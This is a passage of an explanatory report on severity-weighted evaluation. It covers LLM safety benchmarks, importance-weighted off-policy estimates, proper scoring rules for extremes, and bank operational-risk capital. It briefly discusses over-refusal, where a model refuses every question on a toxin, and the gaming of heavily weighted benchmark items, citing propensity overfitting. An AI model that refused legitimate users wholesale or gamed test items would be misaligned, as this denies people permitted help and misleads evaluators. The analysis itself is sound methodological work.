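| | Gemma 3 4B | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Errors of severity 3.0 or more | 371 | 41 |
| Share of all answers | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Slope b | 1.04 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, Gemma is very slightly better. If a severe error counts for more than about 1.2 ordinary ones, Mistral is better, and at a weight of 10, Gemma's weighted error total is about 50% higher than Mistral's. This pair isn't among the 31 because the confidence intervals for their slopes overlap. Across all pairs with similar error rates, Wang found 58 in which the two models differed significantly in how often they made errors of severity 3.0 or more.

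Part of the ninefold difference may come from the scoring. Answers normally received the average of two judges' ratings, but the second rating was missing for a non-random set of answers from small models such as Gemma 3 4B. A single rating is more likely to be extreme than an average of two. Even the averaged ratings had a reliability of only 0.55, where 1 is perfect, and an audit found that a third of the answers rated 2.0 should have been rated lower. Still, the difference would have to shrink a great deal before equal weights and severity weights agreed on which model was better.

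"Severity" here also means how wrong an answer is. An invented minor medieval battle gets a worse rating than a slightly wrong drug dose, although the wrong dose could kill someone. The study shows that the mix of errors differs between models, but a safety benchmark would need ratings of each error's consequences.

### Coarser scales and predictions from minor errors

Merging some of the nine severity levels changed the ranking of the models by slope almost completely. Wang had decided in advance that the new ranking should have a correlation of at least 0.85 with the original, but the correlation was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five.

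This result is probably specific to the slope. For most models, the procedure fits the slope to errors rated 2.5 or higher on a four-level scale. If ratings are whole numbers, only two levels remain, so the slope can change a lot when a few answers move from one level to the next. An average severity, or a count of errors above a fixed level, should be less sensitive. But designers who use a scale of 1 to 5 make a similar choice when they decide where one level ends and the next begins, and they seldom publish scores recalculated with other boundaries.

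The choice of starting point can reverse a conclusion. With the starting points that the procedure selected, the correlation between model size and slope was −0.56, so larger models tended to have shallower slopes, meaning a higher proportion of very severe errors among their serious ones. When Wang started every model at 1.5, the correlation became +0.84. Both results can be true, since larger models may make fewer moderate errors but still make the few most severe ones. Whether larger models appear to make worse mistakes therefore depends on which part of the severity scale is considered.

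Heavy weights would be less necessary if minor errors predicted severe ones, because a benchmark could then measure the common, minor errors precisely and use them to estimate the severe ones. Wang tried this by fitting the slope to errors on easy questions and using it to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions put the models in roughly the right order, with a correlation of 0.44, but only 4 of the 21 came within a factor of 1.5 of the true count, and the other 17 were all too low.

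Minor and severe errors also differed in kind. Human raters classified 71% of the mildest errors as failures to retrieve a fact and none as inventions. They classified 39% of the most severe errors as inventions and 14% as retrieval failures. If dangerous behaviour follows the same pattern, adding even many routine items to a safety benchmark would provide little information about how often a model fails on severe ones.

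### Severe errors on a few questions

Severe errors may also come from a small part of a benchmark. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could lead to serious mismanagement of the patient, and choosing one of these counted as a high-risk error. A second radiologist labelled all the options without seeing the first labels.

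When the models answered without reference material, they made high-risk errors on 12.0% of questions on average. On each of the 15 worst questions, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models (52.9% to 97.1%) made such an error. These figures imply that those 15 questions, 7.5% of the total, produced between 35% and 59% of all high-risk errors.

A score that gave high-risk errors a large weight would therefore depend heavily on those 15 questions. This affects the models' scores more than their ranking. A question that 33 of the 34 models get wrong in a dangerous way lowers nearly every score by the same amount and separates only one model from the rest, whereas a question that 18 get wrong separates the models about as well as any question can. Designers who want to know which model is safest would do better to put more weight on questions that about half the models get wrong, while those who want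 to know whether any model is safe enough need both kinds.

Nearly universal failure could also mean that the question is faulty. If the answer key is wrong, the best models will be marked wrong. With equal weights, one faulty question in 200 lowers a model's score by half a percentage point, which most designers can accept. With a weight of 25, it could decide the ranking, so experts should recheck the items that most models fail before anyone applies the weights.

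Wind and colleagues also compared ways of giving the models reference material, and one of these comparisons reverses under severity weights. The standard method gives the model passages from a radiology website, while the "agentic" method gives it a structured report that another AI system has compiled from the same website in several steps.

| | Standard method | Agentic method |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 24.0% | 21.9% |
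| High-risk errors | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Other errors | 14.4% | 11.6% |

The agentic method is more accurate than the standard method but makes more high-risk errors. The two methods tie if a high-risk error counts as much as four ordinary errors, and the standard method scores better at any heavier weight. Most clinicians would probably give a mistake that could seriously harm a patient more than four times the weight of an ordinary error.

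However, the reversal rests on a small gap of 0.7 points in high-risk errors, or 1.4 questions out of 200, averaged over the 34 models. Testing many models does little to make this estimate more reliable, because they all answered the same 200 questions and tend to fail the same ones. A different set of questions could easily have removed the gap or widened it. The models' confidence gives some independent support for preferring the standard method. The models chose a dangerous wrong answer with high confidence on 5.7% of questions with the standard method, compared with 8.0% with the agentic method, and a confident mistake is harder for a doctor to notice.

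## Machine-learning experiments with importance-weighted estimates

Engineers who run search engines, advertising systems and chatbots often want to know how a new version would perform before they release it. They can estimate this by reweighting records of the old version's performance to represent the new one. Some records then count hundreds of times as much as others, so this research shows how heavy weights affect an estimate, and what happens when an algorithm optimizes that estimate.

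### Inverse-propensity weighting

The usual method is inverse-propensity weighting, a form of importance weighting. A policy is a rule for choosing responses, usually with some randomness, and a response's propensity is the probability that the old policy would choose it. For every record, the system stores the response, its propensity and how well it turned out. An engineer then works out how likely the new policy is to give the same response, and divides that by the propensity to get the weight:

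estimate = (1 ÷ number of records) × Σ result × (probability under new policy ÷ probability under old policy)

The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many sets of records, as long as the old policy had some chance of giving every response the new one might give. The estimate from any one set can still be far off.

Suppose people ask a chatbot about drug doses. The old version refers them to a pharmacist 99.9% of the time and names a dose 0.1% of the time. The new version names a dose half the time and otherwise refers them to a pharmacist. If 2% of referrals and 20% of named doses do some harm, the new version's true harm rate is 11%. In the old version's records, a named dose has a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.001, or 500, and a referral has a weight of about 0.5.

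A typical log of 1,000 conversations has 20 harmful referrals and one named dose. If that dose was harmful, the estimate is (20 × 0.5 + 500) ÷ 1,000, or 51%. If it was harmless, the estimate is 1%. The estimate depends heavily on one record, and neither value is close to 11%. About 37% of logs would contain no named dose, which also gives an estimate of about 1%. A log with two harmful doses would give an impossible estimate of 101%.

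### Clipping and self-normalisation

Clipping caps the weights. With a cap of 50, the one harmful dose would raise the estimate to 6% instead of 51%. Self-normalisation keeps the original weights but divides the weighted total by their sum instead of by the number of records, so the estimate cannot exceed 100%. The table shows how the methods would perform in the example over many logs of 1,000 conversations.

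| Method | Average estimate (true rate 11%) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary weights | 11% | 22 points |
| Weights clipped at 50 | 2% | 2 points |
| Self-normalised weights | 9% | 16 points |

Clipping has the smallest typical error here, about 9 points including the bias, but it nearly always makes the new version look much safer than it is. Collecting more records would not reduce this bias unless the engineer also raised the cap. The bias from self-normalisation comes mostly from logs with no named doses, and it shrinks towards zero as the log grows.

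*Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Jeunen and Gupta, 2026) gives a better correction for large logs. The method subtracts a fixed baseline from every result before weighting it and adds the baseline back at the end. Jeunen and Gupta prove that, with enough data, the best baseline never gives a larger error than self-normalisation and usually gives a smaller one. They still consider self-normalisation a convenient default for very small samples. The chatbot example is effectively a very small sample, because only one or two of its thousand records include a named dose. The best baseline would leave a standard error of 20 points there, so self-normalisation does better.

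A benchmark's weighted failure rate already divides by the total weight. This introduces no bias, because the designer fixes the items and weights in advance, so the total is the same for every model.

### Learning from a noisy estimate

Estimating how well one new policy performs is easier than searching for the best policy. A policy that resembles the old one has weights near 1 and a precise estimate, while a very different policy has a few huge weights and a noisy estimate. An algorithm that picks the policy with the best estimate therefore tends to pick one that looks good partly by chance, as a developer does by publishing the best of ten test results.

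Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, dealt with this by penalising noise. Their algorithm minimises

estimated loss + λ × √(variance ÷ number of records)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on four datasets in which each item can have several labels. An old system, trained on 5% of the data, guessed the labels, and the algorithm saw only these guesses and how many labels each one got wrong. Compared with clipped weights alone, the penalty reduced errors on new items by between 0.3% and 25%, depending on the dataset and the optimisation method. The size of the gain varied a lot, but all eight comparisons favoured the penalty and were statistically significant.

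*Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) builds on the same variance-penalized objective and notes that when the variance is small, the error bound shrinks as 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the number of records. A variance penalty would help less with a safety benchmark, where every model faces the same items and weights and the standard errors differ less. It could also mislead, since a model that passes all ten heavily weighted items has an estimated variance close to zero.

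### Propensity overfitting

The penalty did not solve a second problem, which Swaminathan and Joachims call propensity overfitting in another 2015 paper, *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*. In propensity overfitting, an algorithm improves the estimate by changing the weights, whereas in ordinary overfitting it learns accidental patterns in the results.

In their example, there are 1,000 questions and 1,000 possible answers, with one right answer to each question. A right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one earns 1. The old policy answers at random, so every answer in its log has a propensity of 1 in 1,000. Suppose no question appears twice in the log, and a new policy always repeats the logged answers, nearly all of which are wrong. Every record then has a weight of 1,000, so the new policy's estimated score is at least 1,000 points per question, although no policy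 can earn more than 2.

If answers are scored by penalty instead, with 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, a policy can game the estimate in the opposite way, by avoiding every logged answer. Its weight is then 0 on every record, so its estimated penalty is 0, the best possible score.

Averaging the weights across the log reveals the problem with both policies. Correct weights should average about 1, but here they average 1,000 for one policy and 0 for the other. Swaminathan and Joachims ran this check on the same four datasets. These are the results for one of them, TMC, which has 22 possible labels per item.

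| Learning method | Average weight | Wrong labels per new item |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 1 | 3.44 |
| Ordinary weights, errors scored as penalties | 0.00 | 17.31 |
| Ordinary weights, results scored as rewards | 2.80 | 2.15 |
| Self-normalised weights | 0.94 | 2.07 |
| Training on all the correct labels | not applicable | 1.19 |

With penalties, the algorithm learned to avoid whatever the old system had done. It ended up with an average weight of zero and got 17 of the 22 labels wrong per item, compared with 11 for random guessing. It was already using clipping and the variance penalty, but a policy that avoids everything the old system did has no variance in its weighted results, so the variance penalty had no effect.

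This is the closest experimental parallel to gaming heavy items. An optimiser improved a weighted estimate by exploiting the estimate's errors, and performance on new items got much worse. The version with rewards also exploited the weights, as its average weight of 2.80 shows, but it made 38% fewer errors than the old system. A developer who trains against a severity-weighted benchmark could similarly patch the heavy items and also make the model safer, so evidence of gaming does not rule out improvement.

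Self-normalisation fixed most of the problem, since repeating or avoiding the logged answers no longer changes the scale of the estimate. The variance penalty was still needed. On TMC, training with self-normalised weights but no penalty left 3.61 wrong labels per item, slightly more than the old system had.

Neither correction would stop a developer from gaming a benchmark. The learning algorithm could change its own weights by choosing different responses, whereas a developer faces fixed weights and changes the results on the items with the largest weights. Dividing by the total weight does not prevent this. In both cases, a test on new items reveals the problem, as in the last column of the table.

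### Weights in the training of deep networks

A developer could also copy a benchmark's severity weights into training, so that mistakes on severe examples count for more. It isn't obvious that this would change the finished model.

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, heavier weights made the networks choose the favoured class more often. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most of the weights they tried.

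The likely reason is that a large network can classify every training example correctly. Importance weights determine which training errors a model makes when it can't avoid them all. If a network makes no errors on its training data, the weights have no such effect, and its behaviour on new images depends mainly on which examples were in that data.

On average, 82% of 17 models trained with different importance weights agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random starting points. This comparison slightly understates the effect of the weights, because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the random disagreement. Stronger evidence comes from other experiments, in which the effect also faded with a second pair of image classes, with another training algorithm, and after the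 researchers deliberately mislabelled 5% of the training images.

The effect of weighting depends heavily on how long the model is trained. Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment with BERT, an early language model, on paraphrase recognition. Developers typically train BERT for three or four passes through the data on such a task, but the most heavily weighted versions took more than 100 to settle, so a developer who stops after a few passes would still see an effect. L2 regularisation, which discourages large values inside the network, also preserved some of the effect, but the size of the effect then depended partly on how strong the regularisation was, which has nothing to do with severity.

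Later papers mostly refined this result. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that, in simple models, the weights affect how fast training converges when the classes can be perfectly separated. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the benefit after limited training depends on how well the weights make the training data resemble the target data and on how they affect the margin, which is the distance between the examples and the boundary separating the classes. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), again found a strong early effect that faded.

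When Byrd and Lipton removed some of the images of one class, the networks predicted the other class more often, and reweighting the remaining images did not correct this. For a developer who wants a model to handle severe requests better, adding varied examples of such requests is therefore probably safer than increasing the weight of a few. These were small classification experiments, however, and the results may not carry over exactly to safety training in a large chatbot.

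### Even weights with poor coverage

*Causal Judge Evaluation* tested inverse-propensity weighting on modern language models, with 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The logged responses came from Llama 3.3 70B, and the task was to estimate the quality of four other configurations, including a larger Llama model and one that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-5 graded every response to provide reference scores, while the estimates used scores from a judge about 16 times cheaper. The researchers compared 13 methods in 16,250 runs, varying the number of prompts and the share of responses whose GPT-5 grades were available to the methods.

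The weight of a response is the probability that the new model would write that text, divided by the probability that the old one would. Small differences in probability at each word multiply, so the weights become extreme. The paper reports the effective sample size, which measures how evenly the weight is spread, and a tail index, which measures how quickly very large weights become rare. If the index is below 2, the variance is infinite and the usual standard error is unreliable.

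| Configuration | Effective sample size, raw weights | Tail index, raw weights | Effective sample size after smoothing | Share of logged responses typical of this configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new random seed | 26% | 1.08 | 99% | 80% |
| Same model, different instructions | 0.6% | 0.56 | 95% | 49% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 0.32 | 82% | 19% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 0.13 | 85% | 26% |

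For the last three configurations, nearly 5,000 responses were equivalent to only about 20 to 35 equally weighted ones. The researchers then smoothed the weights by making them rise or fall steadily with the judge's score. After smoothing, every tail index was above 10, which suggests the weights were well behaved, but the rankings hardly improved. Self-normalised raw weights put 38% of pairs of configurations in the right order and smoothed weights 47%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

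Much of the failure occurred because only 19% of the logged responses (last column) resembled what the larger model would typically write, and no weighting can recover information about responses that are mostly missing. A high effective sample size shows that the weight is not concentrated on a few records, but the records may still be unlike the larger model's responses.

The probabilities were also unreliable. The first configuration in the table used the same model with the same instructions, so every weight should have been 1, giving an effective sample size of 100%. The actual effective sample size was 26%. The researchers could not separate the effect of these errors from that of poor coverage.

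If a single record still dominates the weights, or their tail index stays below 1, the paper recommends a test with real users. A better option is to generate new responses from each model, which avoids these weights altogether. This method ranked 94% of pairs correctly on average when the judge's scores were corrected against a sample of GPT-5's grades. Because the reference scores came from GPT-5, the 94% measures agreement with that language model and does not show that users would agree.

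### Estimating rare failures

Generating new responses works well for common behaviour, but severe failures may be too rare to appear. The most direct remedy is to repeat the same prompt many times. Broadwater (2026) did this in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, using four models and about 225 prompts from the categories of AIR-BENCH. A standard test, which used each prompt three times, found no failures in 82% of model-prompt pairs. Broadwater then repeated each prompt 20 to 100 times, depending on how much randomness the model settings allowed. Models with similar scores on the short test had failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two.

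Broadwater also reports that estimated failure rates rose with the number of samples, and concludes that short tests systematically underestimate risk. This is odd, because more samples should make an average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. If a model fails a prompt 5% of the time, the expected estimate is 5% with either three samples or 100. The chance of seeing at least one failure does rise, from 14% to 99%. Short tests therefore miss some unreliable prompts but overestimate the failure rate of others, and these errors should cancel in an average over many prompts.

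Repeated sampling is affordable for a benchmark with ten heavy items, but it becomes impractical for failures that happen once in a million responses.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested two methods of estimating how often a random input would make a very small language model produce a particular token (a word or part of a word). The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, and Wu and Hilton measured them by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

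Importance sampling searches for inputs likely to trigger the output, then weights the results to undo the effect of the search. Angell and colleagues' method uses the same correction but alters the model instead of the inputs. Extrapolation uses the numbers inside the model on ordinary inputs to estimate how often they would reach the values that produce the output, so it does not need to find a triggering input. One version splits each set of internal numbers into two parts and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It assumes the two parts are independent.

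Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, and both beat ordinary sampling. Some methods often gave estimates of exactly zero, which the accuracy measure could not handle. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted every method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to known true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. The results show which methods' estimates contain useful information about rare outputs, but they overstate how accurate the raw estimates would be.

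Parulekar and Liu instead use an accuracy measure that allows estimates of zero and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also propose a new method that breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million event might be six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Estimating the probability of each step takes far fewer samples than estimating the probability of the event directly.

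The best method depended on how heavily underestimates and overestimates were penalized. When the two counted about equally, the new method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on two of three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, extrapolation could do better because its estimates tended to be too high. An auditor worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer extrapolation, but someone who has to investigate every alarm might not.

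The measure also has an optional "rarity premium" that gives rarer events more weight. At a setting of 1, the same proportional error counts 10,000 times as much for a one-in-a-billion event as for a one-in-100,000 event. Reporting the true probability is still the best strategy for each event at any setting, but a high premium would make the overall accuracy score depend on the few rarest events, as heavy severity weights do.

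Both studies could check their estimates because the models were tiny and the inputs came from simple, known distributions. Neither measured harmful behaviour, and Broadwater did not compare failure rates with those in real use. The methods are promising for finding rare failures, but there is little evidence yet that they can predict how often a deployed chatbot will cause serious harm.

### Correct weights and chosen weights

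The weight of 500 in the chatbot example follows from two probabilities, so anyone who knows them can calculate it and show that clipping it at 50 lowers the average estimate from 11% to 2%. Severity weights, however, are judgments, so data cannot show that lowering one from 500 to 50 has biased the score.

Severity weights also lack the checks that exposed faulty importance weights, which should average 1 and should all equal exactly 1 when the two models are identical. A designer who makes every severe failure count twice as much as it should will see nothing wrong in the results.

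This limits which techniques designers can borrow. Clipping and smoothing reduce noise by changing the weights, so applying them to severity weights changes the value judgment about how much each kind of harm counts. Designers can make the estimate more precise without changing that judgment by running heavily weighted items more often, or by searching for rare failures and then correcting for the search.

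Designers can still clip the part of an item's weight that corrects for exposure, and estimate the bias this adds, but only if they record that part separately from the severity.

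## Risk analysis of extreme events: forecast scores and bank capital

Weather forecasters and banks have long had to judge estimates of rare, very large events. Unlike the designers of severity weights, they can compare their estimates with what happened. Forecasters found that an obvious way to emphasise disasters when scoring forecasts rewards people who always predict one. Banks tried to calculate how much they could lose in the worst year out of a thousand, but regulators decided to abandon the method after about a decade.

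### The forecaster's dilemma

People tend to judge forecasts only after a disaster. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) cites the example of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter for not warning the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

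Suppose a flood has a 1% chance of happening each day. One forecaster honestly forecasts 1% every day, and another always forecasts 90%. A common score is the squared error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecast | Average squared error on flood days | Average squared error on all days |
|---|---|---|
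| Always 90% | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| Honest 1% | 0.98 | 0.01 |

On flood days the exaggerator looks almost perfect. Over all days, the exaggerator's error is about 80 times as large as the honest forecaster's.

The same bias appears in ordinary business forecasts. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023), a follow-up to *Forecaster's Dilemma*, uses the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday. A manager who checks the demand forecast only on such days will find it too low, even if it is right on average. Forecasters who know this can exaggerate demand without penalty, because nobody checks their forecasts on the other days.

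A safety benchmark made up only of dangerous requests rewards over-refusal, just as scoring forecasts only on flood days rewards exaggerating the risk of floods. If 1% of the questions people ask about a certain toxin come from someone planning an attack, a model that refuses every one gets a perfect score on the attackers' questions, but 99% of its refusals in real use are mistakes.

Lerch and colleagues simulated the problem with 10,000 outcomes drawn from a bell curve. A "perfect" forecaster knew everything that could be known in advance about each outcome, and an "extremist" had the same information but added a large constant to every forecast. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as high overall (6.96 against 0.67) but lower on the largest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

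This reversal depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the simulation gave the perfect forecaster much better advance information, it scored best on the extreme outcomes too. By analogy, a test of dangerous requests is not very misleading if a model can easily tell them from harmless ones, because a careful model will then score almost as well as one that refuses everything. The test is more misleading when a student and an attacker might word their questions identically.

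### Heavier weights on disasters

Giving disasters a heavier weight, instead of counting nothing else, causes a milder version of the same problem. A score is called proper if forecasters get the best average result by reporting what they really believe. Squared error is proper, but it stops being proper if the evaluator multiplies it by a weight that depends on what happened. If an event has probability p and the evaluator multiplies the error by W whenever it occurs, the forecast with the best average score is

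best forecast = W × p ÷ (W × p + 1 − p)

If an event has a 1% chance of happening and a weight of 100, the forecast that scores best is about 50%. The same would be true for an AI monitor that reports the probability that an agent's next action is harmful, if the benchmark counted each harmful action 100 times as heavily as a harmless one.

A heavy weight on severe items can be right when a test scores decisions, such as refusals, rather than probabilities. If helping an attacker is 100 times as bad as refusing an honest user, a model should refuse any request with more than about a 1% chance of coming from an attacker. A test rewards that policy only if the test includes harmless requests at a realistic rate.

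### Threshold-weighted scores

Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, emphasise extremes without rewarding exaggeration. Their method needs a forecast of the whole distribution, such as the probability that a river will stay below one metre, two metres, three metres and so on. It calculates a squared error for every height and adds these up, with a weight for each height:

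score = ∫ w(z) × (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and w(z) is the weight at z. The term 1{y ≤ z} equals 1 if the actual outcome y was at most z, and 0 otherwise. With equal weights, the score is a standard measure called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS).

The weight applies to the question of whether the river will rise above three metres, on dry days as well as wet ones. In the flood example, a weight of 100 raises the honest forecaster's average error from 0.01 to about 1 and the exaggerator's from 0.80 to 80, so the honest forecaster still has the lower error.

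*Weighted scoring rules*, a page of the scoringrules software documentation, describes an equivalent method that is easier to picture. An evaluator can transform the forecast and the outcome, then score them in the ordinary way. To focus on floods above three metres, for instance, the evaluator would treat every height below three metres as exactly three.

The next table shows the average scores from the simulation by Lerch and colleagues. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the long-run distribution. The scores in the last column give weight only to levels above the 95th percentile.

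| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

Threshold weighting puts the perfect forecaster back in first place and the extremist in last. But the perfect forecaster's lead over the unconditional forecaster shrinks from about a fifth to about a twentieth, because concentrating on the extremes discards most of the evidence that separates a well-informed forecaster from an uninformed one.

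Lerch and colleagues then compared four statistical models that forecast US inflation and economic growth from 1985 to 2011. Two models used only a variable's own history, while the other two also used unemployment and interest rates. Within each pair, one model had fixed settings and the other let them change over time. The table below shows the average CRPS for inflation in the current quarter, and its middle column covers only the roughly 10% of quarters with the highest inflation.

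| Model | All quarters | High-inflation quarters only | Threshold-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history, changing | 0.143 | 0.236 | 0.018 |
| Several variables, changing | 0.162 | 0.302 | 0.022 |
| Own history, fixed | 0.167 | 0.214 | 0.026 |
| Several variables, fixed | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.027 |

The model that is worst over all quarters looks best on the high-inflation quarters alone. On those quarters, all four models appear to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes little sense. Threshold weighting restores the original ranking of the models, though the differences between them are generally less statistically significant than with the unweighted score.

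A benchmark designer could borrow this idea by giving every request on a topic the same heavy weight, including the harmless ones. The extra weight then doesn't change the trade-off between helping an attacker and refusing a student. If one of those mistakes is much worse than the other, the designer should set their relative weights separately and openly.

### Extremes that scores cannot detect

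Threshold weighting removes the reward for exaggeration, but there are still few observations of disasters. In another simulation, Lerch and colleagues compared forecasts using 100 observations from a distribution with frequent extremes. As they moved the threshold further out, statistical tests identified the better forecast less often, and some weighted scores increasingly favoured the forecast that underestimated the extremes. If no observation exceeds the threshold, the forecast that gave the extremes the lowest probability gets the best score.

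The flood example has the same problem. There is a 37% chance that 100 days will pass without a flood, and in that case a forecaster who put the daily risk at 0.1% scores better than the honest one who said 1%. Likewise, a safety test in which no model fails a severe item would favour the developer who gave the lowest estimate of the risk. *Localizing strictly proper scoring rules* describes newer scores that keep more of the information about the region of interest and make tests more powerful, but these scores still need some events to occur.

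Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that even with unlimited data, a forecast can come arbitrarily close to the best expected score under any proper score and still be badly wrong about the extremes. Their proof mixes the correct forecast with a tiny share of another forecast that has more extreme outcomes. As that share shrinks, the expected score approaches the best possible, but the other forecast still determines the mixture's most extreme outcomes.

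Suppose a system does 1 unit of harm a year, except for a one-in-a-million chance each year of doing a billion units. Its average harm is about 1,001 units a year. A forecaster who leaves out the catastrophe puts the average at 1 unit, but their expected CRPS is only 0.001 worse than that of the correct forecast, and both scores are about 1,000. In every year without the catastrophe, this forecaster gets the better score.

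The theorem concerns the far end of the tail, including the largest possible outcome and how quickly very large outcomes become rarer. Brehmer and Strokorb note that users often need something less extreme, such as a high percentile or the average of the worst outcomes, and that scores work better for these. Even then, a score can vary so much that realistic samples are too small. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates AI models that predict whole distributions, lists both the theorem and the need for large samples among its limitations.

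### Capital for the worst year in a thousand

Operational risk is the risk that a bank will lose money through failures of its processes, staff or systems, or through outside events such as fraud. It includes fines and lawsuits. Most of these losses are small, but a few are enormous. By early 2014, penalties for rigging LIBOR, a widely used interest rate, had reached $5.8 billion.

The international Basel II rules let large banks use their own models to calculate how much capital to hold against such losses, and American regulators required them to. The model had to estimate a yearly loss that the bank would exceed only once in a thousand years, known as the 99.9% value at risk. Ames, Schuermann and Scott (2014), in *Bank Capital for Operational Risk*, note that many banks had no more than 10 or 15 years of data.

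Most banks estimated how often losses occurred, fitted a curve to their sizes, and simulated a large number of years. In the worst simulated years, one event usually caused most of the losses, so the capital requirement depended on how far the fitted curve extended beyond the largest losses on record. Those largest losses also had the most influence on the curve. In one real but disguised case, Ames and colleagues found that curves implying capital of $500 million, $1 billion and $5 billion fitted a bank's data almost equally well.

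A simplified example shows how much a single loss can matter. Suppose a bank has had 100 losses above $1 million in ten years, or ten a year, and losses that are ten times rarer are about 6.3 times as large. A once-in-a-thousand-years loss is 10,000 times rarer than a loss above $1 million. That is four factors of ten, so its estimated size is $1 million × 6.3⁴, or about $1.6 billion.

The bank then has one more loss, of $300 million. Refitting the curve raises the multiplier from 6.3 to about 7.1, which increases the estimated capital requirement by about $900 million, to $2.5 billion.

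Even before that loss, the 95% interval for the estimate would be about $0.4 billion to $6.7 billion. This interval may still be too narrow, since the usual formulas assume a large sample. Larsen (2015) warns that this assumption is hard to justify when capital depends on a few rare losses. In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), Cope, Mignola and colleagues asked whether banks could meet the 99.9% standard with the data they had, and called many of the problems "insurmountable".

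### Shared losses and missing rewards

Banks pooled their loss records to get more data. The largest consortium, ORX, had 65 members and about 350,000 losses by 2014. Pooling is sensible when losses are rare, but it also meant that one bank's disaster could raise other banks' capital requirements. ORX removed details that could identify a bank, so a bank that had never helped to set LIBOR could not easily show that a LIBOR penalty was irrelevant to its business. Ames and colleagues also describe how a large loss could have no visible effect on capital or increase it hugely, depending on the loss's category.

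More data would also have helped little in checking the estimates. Ten years of records from 65 banks give 650 bank-years. If every bank's estimate of its 99.9% level were correct, we should expect fewer than one loss above the estimates in those records. If every estimate were half what it should be, the example's curve implies only one or two.

The models also gave banks little reason to improve. After a large loss, a bank would usually fix whatever had gone wrong, but its capital requirement would still rise because the loss was now in the model's data. Banks could submit expert judgments about their controls, but American regulators worried that banks would game them, and the industry believed that these judgments could only raise capital requirements. AI evaluators can retest an improved model on the same severe items, or new ones of the same kind, while a bank cannot replay the past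 ten years with better controls.

Removing outliers would have made the models more stable, but the outliers contained much of the information about extreme losses. Ames and colleagues suggested instead that regulators set the shape of the curve for all banks and let each bank estimate its scale. In the example, holding the multiplier at 6.3 would have limited the increase from the $300 million loss to less than 1%. Most of the uncertainty would then be in the regulators' choice of 6.3, and a mistake in that choice would affect every bank in the same direction.

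### The replacement

In March 2016, the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed removing internal models from the rules. The committee, which sets international banking standards, said the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices had made banks' results hard to compare and reduced confidence in their capital ratios. Comparability matters just as much for a benchmark, whose main purpose is often to rank systems from different developers.

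The replacement is a single formula based on a bank's financial statements and its own past losses. In the final standard, the capital requirement for a large bank is

capital = B × ln(e − 1 + (L ÷ B)^0.8)

where B depends on the size of the bank's business, L is 15 times its average yearly operational loss over ten years, and e is about 2.718. If L equals B, the capital requirement is simply B.

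Suppose the bank in the example loses $50 million in an average year, and L equals B. The extra $300 million loss raises the ten-year average to $80 million a year, which increases the capital requirement by about 16%, compared with 58% under the internal model. The formula is more stable because it does not extrapolate to a once-in-a-thousand-years loss. It is also cruder, since two banks with the same accounts and loss history get the same requirement even if one has much better controls.

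According to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*, the version published in December 2017 leaves the use of loss data to national regulators. If a regulator excludes loss data, a bank's capital requirement depends only on the size of its business. This is the most stable option, but even a decade of disastrous losses would not affect the bank's requirement.

### Expected shortfall

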